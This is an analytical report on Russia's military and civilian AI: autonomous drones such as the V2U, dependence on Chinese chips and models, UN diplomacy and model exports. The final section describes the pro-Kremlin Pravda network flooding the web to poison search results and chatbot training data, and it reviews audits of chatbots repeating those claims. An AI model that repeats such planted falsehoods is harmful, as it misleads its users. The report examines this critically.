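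CSIS has much better evidence of how Russia picks its weapons. Volunteers first built the Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, in their garages, and it first appeared in battle reports in May 2024. After it proved effective, the state paid to expand production and put a company in charge. A basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and a version with better cameras and a satellite link costs around $5,000. The Lancet, an established Russian attack drone, costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched some 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. At these prices the Lancets cost $20 million, and the Molniyas would have cost $11 million even if all were the expensive version. These figures count launches, and CSIS doesn't give hit rates for either drone.

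The AI in a Molniya drone is simple. A human operator picks the target and locks on to it, and the drone's computer then follows that moving shape in the camera image, without identifying whether it is a tank or a tractor. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone carries on to the target by itself.

Kronshtadt, which depended on state contracts, had more ambitious plans and did much worse. In 2021 it promised a combat aircraft that would direct a swarm of ten small drones, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down its large Orion drone. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

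The army spreads successful tools through training. Volunteers set up Project Archangel in 2022 to teach drone flying, and it grew to have centres in about 20 cities. The Defence Ministry copied parts of the idea in August 2024 with Rubicon, a unit whose members both fight and teach, and then made Rubicon the core of a new drone branch of the armed forces. Bondar thinks Russia often trails Ukraine in invention but quickly scales up whatever works.

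### The V2U

The V2U is a small winged drone that carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over about 40 to 60 kilometres. It reportedly searches for and chooses its own targets using a camera and an onboard neural network, whereas most attack drones need a person to choose the target. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and says Russia keeps developing it despite civilian casualties.

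The best evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or any other external communication system, so nobody could steer them after launch and there was no signal to jam. Those recovered in June and July contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them.

The drone's lack of a modem could mean that it chooses its own targets, or that it simply flies to coordinates entered beforehand. Its onboard computer makes the second explanation less likely. Ukrainian examiners found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small AI computer for robots and similar machines, and software that reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available program for finding objects in images. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would hardly need to recognise vehicles, though it could use a camera to navigate without satellites.

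CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. It treats this as evidence that the drones decided as a group. But this happened before the modems disappeared, when operators may still have been able to intervene, so it is weaker evidence of autonomy than the later wrecks. The swarming claim is also uncertain. Groups of six or seven fly in formation, and Bondar suggests that they recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but she says this is an inference.

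Claims about other Russian drones call for similar caution. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, claimed that its drones had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which implied that AI was guiding the final approach. Ukrainian specialists, who had no obvious reason to play down a Russian threat, studied the video and told CSIS that the movements looked like a human pilot's.

Chinese companies made the V2U's motors and batteries, and the board that carries the Nvidia computer. To see how typical this is, Bondar identified 705 parts that could support AI in drones in a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from captured weapons: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. US-based companies made about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. China's share of the total was below 9 per cent.

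These figures classify parts by the manufacturer's headquarters, not by how they reach Russia, and CSIS says that China and Hong Kong have become the main route. The count also includes every processor that could in theory support AI. Swiss-based firms made more than a fifth of the processors, and many of those are probably ordinary control chips like those in washing machines and cars. The Nvidia modules are better evidence of serious onboard AI, and examiners found them in a Shahed-136 attack drone and a ZALA reconnaissance drone as well as the V2U. They are easy to smuggle because they are small and a drone needs only one.

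### AI in command systems

For two decades the Russian military has tried to build a single automated system to link sensors, commanders and weapons. It has written many standards and moved to a Russian version of Linux, but it has not got the whole system working at the front. An earlier tactical system reached production by 2018 and then suffered from unreliable data links and jamming. Its apparent successor, Svod, was due for trials in the autumn of 2025.

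Many Russian soldiers made do with AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, until a copy containing spyware began to circulate in early 2025. Civilian developers produced a replacement as part of Glaz/Groza, a software package that connects drone crews with artillery. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, the program sends the coordinates to a tablet, and the gunners receive firing instructions. CSIS says this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes.

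Very little of that gain depends on AI. According to CSIS, Glaz/Groza takes coordinates from the drone's data and uses stored firing tables to calculate the aim. A better language model would add almost nothing. Russia's most useful advance in battlefield command is good ordinary software, which helps explain why a country so far from the AI frontier could build it.

AI plays a larger part in interpreting images and signals, including target recognition and guidance for attack drones. Russian military writers rate this technology at 6 to 9 on a nine-point readiness scale, where 6 roughly means a working prototype and 9 a system proven in use. They rate tools that work with text at only 1 to 3, which is early research, and CSIS found no certified military versions in service.

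Russia has ambitious plans for military text tools. Officers spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents, according to the analysis that CSIS cites, so a reliable assistant could save them a lot of work. Russian planners also want AI to forecast how far and how fast an attack would advance and what losses it would bring, while leaving the decision to the commander, but these forecasts remain experimental. Stronger general-purpose models would help most in this part of command, where Russia has the fewest results so far.

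### Can experience make up for the gap?

The argument for Russia's approach is that combat provides knowledge that computing power can't. In mid-2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a common database of the losses that drones inflict. His ministry later showed a video of the system, which links each operator's footage to a personal number so that commanders can check claimed hits and developers can use the footage to train new models. The video was probably propaganda in part, but the method is sound, because a vision model trained on footage of thousands of real vehicles under camouflage, in smoke and at dusk should do better than one trained on clean pictures.

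A cheap drone can't run a frontier model on board, because its computer has to be small, light and low-power. Even an American manufacturer would install a modest model. When both sides have this limit, price and numbers matter more, and Russia is good at making drones cheaply and in large numbers. A colonel in Russia's new drone branch says that drones now carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions. That is an official claim, but if it is even roughly right, small improvements in cheap drones have large effects.

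Ukraine is gaining the same experience, though, because it fights in the same conditions and faces the same jamming. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in systems for managing drones. Combat experience therefore gives Russia much less of an edge over Ukraine than over armies that have not fought a drone war. If Ukraine shares its data with American and European developers, a Western AI bloc could combine that experience with the strongest models.

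Russia's method also depends on decisions made abroad. Foreign companies can stop publishing new open-weight models, though GigaChat gives Russia a partial substitute. Russia has no similar domestic substitute for the Nvidia module in a V2U drone, and a tighter blockade would at least make such drones more expensive.

Experience with drones probably helps Russia least in cyber operations. To break into a well-defended network, an attacker may have to reason through a large body of unfamiliar code to find a flaw that the network's owners have missed. A somewhat better model might find the flaw first, and a defender with the same model could repair it before anyone else noticed. Mass production does not help find such flaws. Russia has capable hackers, and open-weight models can speed up their routine work, but a developer could reserve its strongest model for its own government and allies.

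The claim is therefore convincing for a war fought with cheap drones over a few dozen kilometres. It is much less convincing as an answer to a bloc with a decisive lead in AI, which might use that lead in cyber operations, intelligence analysis or weapons research without ever needing better drones.

Some of this can be tested. GigaChat 4's parameters are public, so a Western institute could have two equally skilled teams attack the same practice network, one using GigaChat 4 and the other using the best American model. Similar results would suggest that the frontier gap matters less in cyber operations than many people expect, while a large difference would mean that no amount of drone experience closes it. On the battlefield, researchers could compare hits per launch for the same type of drone before and after its software has learned from new combat footage. If the hit rate keeps rising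 while the onboard models stay small, the improvement comes from experience. If Ukraine pulls ahead after gaining access to stronger American models, with similar drones and a similar supply of footage, then frontier models matter on the battlefield too.

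## How dependent is Russia on China for AI?

Russia depends on China most for AI hardware, and China has supplied much less of it than Moscow wants. But Russian companies can download Chinese language models for free, and Beijing cannot take the copies back. If China stopped helping, Russian AI would fall further behind, but most existing systems would keep working.

### T-Bank and the Chinese models

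T-Bank, a large private bank formerly called Tinkoff, is the clearest case of a Russian company building on Chinese AI. In December 2024 its parent group, T-Technologies, released two language models, T-Pro with 32 billion parameters and T-Lite with 7 billion. Both were built on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. T-Bank's engineers used continual pretraining, which means they took a finished model and trained it further, largely on Russian text. According to T-Technologies (2024), this cost 80 to 90 per cent less than training a model from scratch.

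The company supplied that figure without a breakdown, but a rough calculation makes it believable. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer would need more than six months to do that much training. If T-Bank did a tenth as much, the same machine could finish in about three weeks. Viktor Tarnavsky, the bank's AI director, asked why anyone should create expensive models when they could adapt the best one on the market.

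T-Bank used an Alibaba model again for its next generation. T-Tech's *T-pro-it-2.0-AWQ*, a description published with the model, lists Qwen 3 as its base. T-Bank can keep using its old Qwen model indefinitely, but it needed a new one to improve its product. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, T-Bank could switch to another Chinese family, the French Mistral or GigaChat. No single Chinese company therefore has much leverage over T-Bank, though China as a whole has more because so many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

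Other Russian developers do more of the work themselves. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper on T-Bank's model, divides Russian language models into those trained mainly on Russian from the start, such as YandexGPT and GigaChat, and those adapted from foreign models. The Russia Program relays reports that Yandex and Sberbank have also built prominent models on Chinese ones. The claim is doubtful for Sberbank's GigaChat 4, which seems to use DeepSeek's design but not its parameters. It is more plausible for Yandex, given Peskov's admission about the company's platform, though he did not say which country the "first stone" came from.

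Putin's warning about foreign models that carry foreign values ought to apply to Qwen as much as to ChatGPT. The Russia Program cites researchers who found that DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. Much of that line probably suits the Kremlin, but Russia has no say in it.

### What has become of the Chinese chips

Sberbank and T-Bank began testing Chinese accelerators in September 2025, according to three sources quoted in Vedomosti's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026). Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said on state television on 20 May 2026, during Putin's visit to Beijing, that the bank was still not using any. "We are hoping we will be able to use Chinese microchips for GigaChat," he said, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026). He did not name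 the chips or a supplier.

The most likely Chinese chips for Sberbank's GigaChat are Huawei's Ascend 950 family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of the 950PR version in 2026. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, takes about eight months to finish each batch, and only a low share of the chips work. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had already ordered $5.6 billion worth, and Alibaba and Tencent wanted them too.

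China could give Russia enough of these chips to repeat American work of 2022 with little effect on its own supply, but bringing Russia near the frontier would mean taking chips from Chinese companies. Under the assumptions used earlier for the H100, about 6,400 chips of that speed, less than 1 per cent of Huawei's target, could finish a training run the size of GPT-4's in three months. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 160,000 chips, or a fifth of the target, in the same time. The true numbers would be higher, because Huawei designed the 950PR for running models and did not expect to ship its training chip, the 950DT, before the last quarter of 2026.

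VTB, Russia's second-largest bank and also state-controlled, has gone further than Sberbank. It says it will replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones after successful tests in March 2026, but it has not disclosed the supplier, price or quantity, according to Rambler's *ВТБ уходит от чипов Nvidia к их конкурентам из Китая*. VTB ran the tests at its AI centre in China, saying that it was difficult to test and obtain equipment in Russia. RB.RU's *Греф заявил о планах Сбера перейти на китайские чипы для GigaChat* reports that the centre already uses Chinese chips and that the bank is creating a cluster to train models for text, speech and images.

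VTB's solution keeps hardware away from Ukrainian drones and may spare a Chinese supplier the risk of shipping chips to Russia, but it also puts the equipment where Chinese officials can shut it down. A banker at another large Russian bank told Vedomosti that nothing really equals Nvidia and that the Chinese products are weaker in both hardware and software. Software matters because developers have spent years writing AI programs for Nvidia's tools and have to adapt them to run well on anything else.

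The supply of AI chips in Russia had improved little by the end of 2026. In August, Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reported that ready-made systems with Chinese graphics processors might reach the Russian market in 2027, but the industry did not expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale. In September, CNews reported that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50 per cent in two months, as memory became more expensive. In November, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* still described a serious shortage of microchips among Russian companies. No large delivery of Chinese accelerators to Sberbank is publicly known.

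Sberbank is also trying to make its own hardware. In January 2026 it bought 41.9 per cent of Element, which accounts for about half of Russia's microelectronics output, but Element makes chips for industry and defence, not AI accelerators. On 30 November Sberbank presented a prototype processor that uses light as well as electronics. Kommersant gives its speed as more than a trillion operations a second. Nvidia's old A100 is rated about 300 times as fast. The two figures may count different kinds of operation, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

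China already supplies Russia with huge quantities of drone parts. *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries*, a US Army paper from December 2025, cites an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russia used Chinese parts and designs to make up to two million small drones that year. Most of the processors in Russia's weapons come from American companies, so Russia depends on China for them mainly as a reseller of other countries' products.

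### Why Chinese foundries refuse Russian orders

When TSMC stopped making Russia's Elbrus and Baikal processors, the Russian government looked into moving production to SMIC and Hua Hong, China's two largest foundries. According to The Russia Program, both were unwilling because they feared American secondary sanctions. It quotes neither company, so this motive is an inference, though a strong one given their business.

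A foundry is unusually exposed to American pressure. SMIC has been under US export restrictions since 2020 but still relies on American and European machines, which need spare parts and servicing. Secondary sanctions could also cut it off from dollar payments and drive away its foreign customers.

Russian orders are too small to justify that risk. Even at only 100 processors per wafer, replacing the 300,000 or so stranded in Taiwan would take 3,000 wafers, and SMIC processes several hundred thousand a month. A shortage of advanced capacity does not explain the refusal, because some of the Russian designs are for 28-nanometre chips, which SMIC can make in quantity without turning Huawei away.

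The threat of US sanctions grew in 2026, when the United States adopted what Russian media call the law on "hellish sanctions". According to Life.ru, Beijing criticised the law, rejected secondary restrictions and said it would defend its interests. Peskov said Moscow did not know when, in what form or even whether Washington would use the law. That uncertainty may be enough to deter a company such as SMIC, because Beijing's objections would not compensate it for losing access to dollars.

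### From Putin's order to a committee

Around the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to expand cooperation with China on AI research. Sberbank soon announced plans for joint projects with Chinese scientists. The US Army paper interprets the order as a sign of growing dependence on Beijing, although it notes that the research was not specifically about Russia's needs in Ukraine.

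The joint communiqué that prime ministers Li Qiang and Mikhail Mishustin issued in St Petersburg on 21 October 2026 is the best public record of what followed Putin's order. Almost two years after the order, the governments were still agreeing to write the working rules for a committee of AI experts. They promised an academic conference in China in 2027, a joint training plan for engineers, more exchanges of young researchers and support for joint research projects. Russian officials would also study China's experience with civilian AI, starting with an exchange in 2027.

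The most concrete technical item is a pilot project in federated learning for industry, medicine and environmental protection. Each institution trains a shared model on its own data and sends the others only the resulting changes to the model, so a Russian hospital could work with a Chinese one without handing over its patients' records. Federated learning does not give Russia more computing power, and the communiqué's section on science and high technology mentions neither chips nor access to Chinese data centres.

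Companies may be cooperating more closely than the governments' documents show, and any military projects would probably be secret. Still, if Russia and China had a major AI achievement to announce, they would normally have done so at such a meeting. According to China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026), they agreed to make AI one of several new drivers of development, which suggests that it is not yet a significant one.

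Putin and Xi had been more ambitious in their joint statement in Beijing on 20 May 2026. They opposed the use of AI by individual states "as a geopolitical tool to maintain a dominant position", as quoted in TASS's *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance*. They did not name the United States, but the description closely fits the bloc that Amodei proposes. They also repeated their intention to cooperate on the military application of AI, bilaterally and in international forums. This could mean sharing weapons technology, but the mention of forums makes it at least as likely that they meant coordinating their positions in talks on military AI.

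The presidents also backed China's plan for a global body to govern AI, Tom's Hardware reports. By October, the prime ministers were promising to make use of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. Russian state media present this as a common cause. Sputnik's *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026) describes a system of equal access and technological sovereignty, free of control by a few Western governments and companies. Russia gets a friendly forum out of it, but China designed the forum. (Russia has its own projects in BRICS and at the UN.)

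### The junior partner

Analysts often call Russia China's junior partner, and in AI the description is hard to dispute. A single ByteDance order from Huawei, worth $5.6 billion, exceeded everything Russian organisations spent on AI in 2025, about $3.4 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate. Huawei would sell its Ascend chips to someone in China if Russia stopped asking for them, but Russia would have no comparable alternative if China refused to sell, because the other countries that make advanced accelerators or the tools for them have joined the sanctions.

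Russia has energy that China wants. China is the top customer for Russian oil and gas, and Moscow expects the war in Iran to increase Chinese demand, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A presidential aide said that Russia's oil exports to China rose by 35 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Overland supplies would become more valuable to Beijing if a conflict closed its sea routes.

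Russia has struggled to turn its energy exports into bargaining power with China. It wanted the May summit to produce a contract for Power of Siberia 2, a pipeline that would carry 50 billion cubic metres of gas a year to China through Mongolia. OSW (2026), a Polish state-funded research institute, found no visible progress and called this a major setback for Russia, though it thought Xi's political support was still valuable to Putin. AsiaOne's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* reports that the two sides had not settled the price. If Russia cannot get China to commit to buying its gas on acceptable terms, it is unlikely to get scarce Chinese chips by offering more gas.

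Battlefield data might be worth more to the Chinese military, which has not fought a major war since 1979. The US Army paper concludes that China is learning about drone swarms and AI-assisted reconnaissance by watching the war in Ukraine. China can do that without Russia's help, but Russia could sell it material that outside observers lack, such as raw footage from its database of drone strikes or recordings of how its drones behave under jamming. There is no public evidence that Russia has traded such material for chips. The paper also points out that China wants AI to close its gap with the United States over the long term, while Russia wants quick tactical gains. Strike footage helps much more with tactical gains than with China's long-term goal.

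Russia's diplomatic support for China gives Moscow little bargaining power, because it has already provided most of that support. In the October communiqué, Russia again recognised Taiwan as part of China and firmly supported Beijing's measures to achieve reunification. This matters for AI because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Moscow could threaten to withdraw its support, but it would risk losing its most important trading partner during a war.

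Mint, relaying the New York Times, reports that some people in Russia worry about relying too much on Chinese technology, even as relations between the governments improve. Putin's warning about the button concerned Western suppliers, but a Russian bank with its AI cluster in China would have the same problem. So far this worry seems to have affected speeches more than purchases. Sberbank is looking for Chinese alternatives to American chips, and its own processor is years from being useful.

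### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US-China dialogue on AI is a good test of how much Russia's partnership counts when China deals with its main rival. Xi and Trump agreed to launch the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Putin arrived in Beijing four days after that summit, according to Lozinskaya's (2026) briefing for the Asia Society. Within about a week, Xi agreed to discuss AI with the United States and signed a statement with Russia against the use of AI for dominance.

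On 25 September, after another Trump-Xi summit, Washington announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing calls the dialogue the China-US AI dialogue. Russia was not a party to either arrangement.

The Kremlin reacted mildly. When the United States and China extended their trade truce in September, Peskov called contact between the world's two largest economies "extremely important" and said Russia was following it closely, Life.ru reports. He did not mention the AI talks, perhaps because he had nothing to add or saw no advantage in complaining about a conversation Russia could not stop. Putin later discussed AI threats with Xi and Trump in Shenzhen, but there is no public sign that this gave Russia a place in the dialogue.

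A channel for AI incidents is most useful between the countries with the most powerful systems, so Russia's exclusion is not evidence of a Chinese snub. Britain and France were not parties either, though both have stronger AI companies than Russia. China also keeps Russia involved in the joint working group and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

China does not need Russia's consent to reach an AI agreement with the United States. If the two countries agreed on limits for frontier training, or on how to respond when an AI system escapes control, they could put most of the agreement into effect through their own companies. Russia could object, but it has no frontier developer whose refusal would undermine the deal. It may first hear of a rule from China after China has agreed to it. Russia therefore has less leverage over AI agreements than over nuclear arms control, where it has always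 been indispensable.

A US-China agreement on AI would not necessarily hurt Russia. An agreement that slowed frontier AI development would give everyone behind the leaders time to catch up, and one on preventing accidents would protect Russians too. The danger for Moscow is that China might agree to limit exports, including chips or open-weight models, in return for something it wants from Washington. No such bargain is publicly known, but Russia would have little power to prevent one.

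### Do sanctions push Russia towards China or slow it down?

The Russia Program argues that completely isolating Russia technologically works against American interests. If Russian developers build on Chinese models and standards, the United States loses the power it had in 2022 to disconnect them and its influence over how they work. The Russia Program recommends keeping restrictions on chips with military uses while encouraging American open-weight models that Russian civilians can use.

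The first part of the argument fits what happened with hardware. Russian banks bought Nvidia's chips until they no longer legally could, then started testing Chinese ones. It also fits other software. In a 2024 study that The Russia Program cites, 30 per cent of companies reported that replacing imports had really meant switching from Western products to Chinese ones.

The argument is weaker for language models. Russian developers could already download Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, and CSIS found that some did, but T-Bank chose Qwen. Sanctions did not force that choice, and a more permissive American policy would not reverse it unless American companies also published better models. The Russia Program recommends open-weight models partly because nobody can switch them off, but that also means they would not restore the power to disconnect Russia. They might preserve some influence over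 technical habits and standards, which would be much less useful in a crisis.

The evidence that sanctions slow Russia is stronger. China has not made up for the steep fall in Russia's recorded imports of AI chips. Chinese foundries have refused to make Russian processors, Sberbank was still hoping for accelerators eight months after it began testing them, and VTB found it easier to set up in China than to bring the equipment to Russia. Sanctions have made Russia want Chinese hardware, but the threat of secondary sanctions and China's own shortage have kept it from getting enough.

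So a Western government that mainly wants to delay Russian AI has good reason to keep the restrictions, even though they push Moscow closer to Beijing. The delay also depends partly on a shortage of Huawei accelerators, which Washington does not fully control. If Huawei solves its production problems and Chinese companies no longer buy everything it makes, Beijing could easily spare a few thousand accelerators, which would help Russia a great deal. The main obstacle would then be fear of American penalties.

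## What can Russia do against a Western lead short of nuclear threats?

Russia is unlikely to match a Western AI bloc using its own chips or China's. It can still try to weaken the bloc by campaigning against it at the UN, selling models to countries outside it, trying to sway public opinion inside it, and stealing or damaging what it builds. Russia has some experience with all of these, though mostly for purposes that have little to do with AI.

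### Votes at the UN

On 24 November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, Kommersant reports. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored the draft. China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to the Russian news site Nakanune.ru. The full Assembly was to take it up in December.

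The Russian text has a harmless-sounding title about supporting the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to 72news, another Russian site. CNews reports that Western states particularly resisted the passages on sharing technology and helping poorer countries develop, and that the text also warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI. That account comes largely from Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy permanent representative, who accused the West of using tricks to delay decisions. Some of the 57 may simply not have wanted to vote for a Russian text during the war in Ukraine.

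An earlier vote makes that quite likely. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations record. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China. Nine months later, a Russian resolution in support of the same panel drew 57 votes against. Russia did better when it joined a majority that others had built than when it sponsored its own text and added a clause about monopolies.

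General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so they don't oblige anyone to sell Russia chips. The United States told the Security Council in September that it opposed global governance of AI, and a larger majority for Russia would not change that. But votes can make it harder for the bloc to present its rules as global ones. India backed the Russian draft a week after the Quad's leaders met in Manila, so a country can evidently accept the bloc's help and still vote against most of its members.

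Russia takes the opposite position on military AI. Its draft left out military uses, and its UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on them. In 2025 Russia was one of five states to vote against a resolution on military AI, which 167 states supported and which only arranged informal talks in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the other four as Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States. On this subject, the United States, the leader of the supposed Western bloc, wants much the same thing as Russia. It feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

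In November 2026 Russia used procedure to slow talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where all 128 parties to a convention on conventional weapons have to agree. On the first day it blocked the agenda by objecting to observers from the European Union and civil society, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The parties eventually agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had stalled deliberately while the Americans looked for a compromise. Russia was the most obstructive opponent of a treaty, but Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news site that relays the diplomats' account.

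These positions fit Russia's interests well because it wants rules that spread civilian AI, where it is behind, and no rules on autonomous weapons, where it already has the V2U. Russia can block a treaty alone in a body that needs consensus. But blocking a treaty only protects Russia's own weapons. It does not slow Western AI, and it leaves the bloc free to build autonomous weapons with better models.

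### Alliances and a quarrel over a name

Putin announced the AI Alliance Network in Moscow in December 2024. Its members included national AI associations from Russia's BRICS partners Brazil, China, India and South Africa, and from countries then outside BRICS, such as Serbia and Indonesia. According to TRT World's *Russia announces AI alliance with BRICS, partners to challenge US dominance*, the network was to support joint research, help members sell AI products in one another's markets, and work on regulation. An association of companies and researchers can do this without any government promising chips, money or political support.

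On 28 May 2026 Putin told the Eurasian Economic Forum that an international AI alliance had been created on Russia's initiative. The Turkish state news agency, Anadolu, quoted him as saying that it had brought together business, scientific and academic circles from many countries. This description closely matches the 2024 network, so he was probably referring to that rather than to a new alliance.

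He also made a new proposal that day, offering to host a high-level meeting on AI in Russia in 2027. Vedomosti reports that it would discuss sovereign models, adapting technology to local needs, and linking computing capacity and power plants across borders. The last item could help Russia most. If a partner that can still buy Nvidia's chips let Russian developers use its data centres, that would ease part of Russia's shortage. But Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access covers large arrangements of this kind, and a partner that ignored it could lose its own supply of chips.

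Russia has also joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, along with China and more than 25 other states, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026). If the organization becomes the main forum for countries outside the American camp, Russia's own alliance will have a smaller role.

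In October Russia objected to the US government's plan to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump had announced the change at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying the older term made the technology sound unreal. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov called the change a cause for concern and a departure from "human-centeredness", by which he meant human control over important decisions and AI that benefits humanity. He also said it fitted an American strategy of technological dominance (Sputnik, *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

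The first half of the complaint is weak, since a new name doesn't take any decisions away from humans. It is also odd coming from a government that opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons. The second half is stronger. Alimov said that technology and resources were concentrating in a few states and corporations, and that "illegitimate" sanctions were becoming routine. Sanctions are what hurt Russian AI. He also wanted developers to comply with national legislation, which in Russia's case would include its censorship laws. The statement shows other governments how Russia would like them to see the bloc, but it contains no threat or offer.

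### Selling sovereign AI

Russia could make the Western bloc less attractive by exporting its own AI systems. Amodei's plan relies on states joining the bloc because they want a share in powerful AI, and a state with another supplier has less reason to join. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chief executive of Sberbank, told Reuters that the bank hoped to find customers in Africa, Asia, Oceania and Latin America, among states that want a national AI system but lack the money to develop one. According to the Atlantic Council, he conceded that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt.

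The admission is believable because a seller gains nothing by inventing it, and it may not prevent a sale. An adequate model is enough for a ministry that wants to sort letters or answer questions about pensions in a local language. The July 2026 AI law lists promotion abroad among its aims, so Sberbank can expect official help.

A customer government's control over a Russian model would depend on what it receives. The Atlantic Council points out that the law does not specify who would manage updates, content filters and customer data. A government would have real control if it got a copy that it could alter and run on its own servers. If it instead sent its questions to a Russian data centre, it would be replacing one foreign supplier with another. Its data would fall under Russian surveillance law, and the supplier could change the filters or end the service, so Putin's warning about the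 button would apply to Russia's customers too.

Moscow therefore has to choose between an honest product and political leverage. GigaChat 4 is free to download, so a government that only wants a copy does not need to sign a contract. Sberbank can instead sell the work of adapting, installing and maintaining the model. Maintenance would create some dependence, as it does with Russian reactors, but a customer can replace software more easily than a nuclear plant.

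Russian models also face strong competition. T-Bank, a Russian company with strong political reasons to start from a Russian model, chose Alibaba's Qwen, and a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta could do the same. The ministry would need accelerators whichever model it chose, and Russia has none to spare. Russia may have an advantage with governments that want strict political filters. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused to answer sensitive questions, and some rulers would prefer that. The Council also warns that a buyer could use such a system to suppress opposition content or flag citizens who ask politically sensitive questions.

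Regnum, a Russian news agency, claims without naming any buyers that Russia already exports AI technology and offers models and training methods to its Eurasian partners. A signed contract with a foreign government to run a Russian model on that government's own servers would be much better evidence. Even a dozen such contracts would not reduce the bloc's lead, though they would give Russia some income and some friends. They would matter more if frontier models turned out to be little more useful to poor countries than older ones.

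### What chatbots repeat

Russia can also try to reach Western publics through Western AI. A network of pro-Kremlin websites, usually called Pravda, has published millions of articles that few people read. According to World Finance's *Russia’s other AI war*, the suspected purpose is to get the articles into search results and AI training data.

A chatbot can pick up a false claim in training or while searching the web for an answer. Even if false articles are a tiny share of the training data, they may be most of the data on an obscure subject, such as a little-known Ukrainian village. Four million articles of 500 tokens each, for example, come to 2 billion tokens, or 0.013 per cent of a training set of 15 trillion. False articles can also make up most of what a web search finds on such a subject.

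NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, published the best-known audit in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and put each to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 34 per cent of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48 per cent and gave no real answer in 18 per cent.

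Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and two colleagues disputed the effect later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to four chatbots. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. Most of these references came in answers to narrow questions about which reliable sources had published little. The researchers concluded that the references resulted from gaps in the available information and that there was little evidence of successful manipulation.

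The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard tested falsehoods that it knew the network had promoted, and in a third of its prompts the tester posed as a propagandist. A chatbot that writes a false article on request is doing what the user asked, so the article is weak evidence of influence by Russian websites. The academic study is closer to ordinary use, but its 13 questions are too few to establish how often the problem occurs. Neither study shows that the Pravda sites caused the errors, because the same stories circulate on social media and in Russian state outlets. Asking the same questions before and after the network began to push a new claim would be more informative.

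So an ordinary user will rarely see the network's stories, but one who asks about a rumour that only Russian sites have covered may well see one. Developers can reduce the problem by blocking known sites from search results, but they will find it harder to remove text that a model has already learned.

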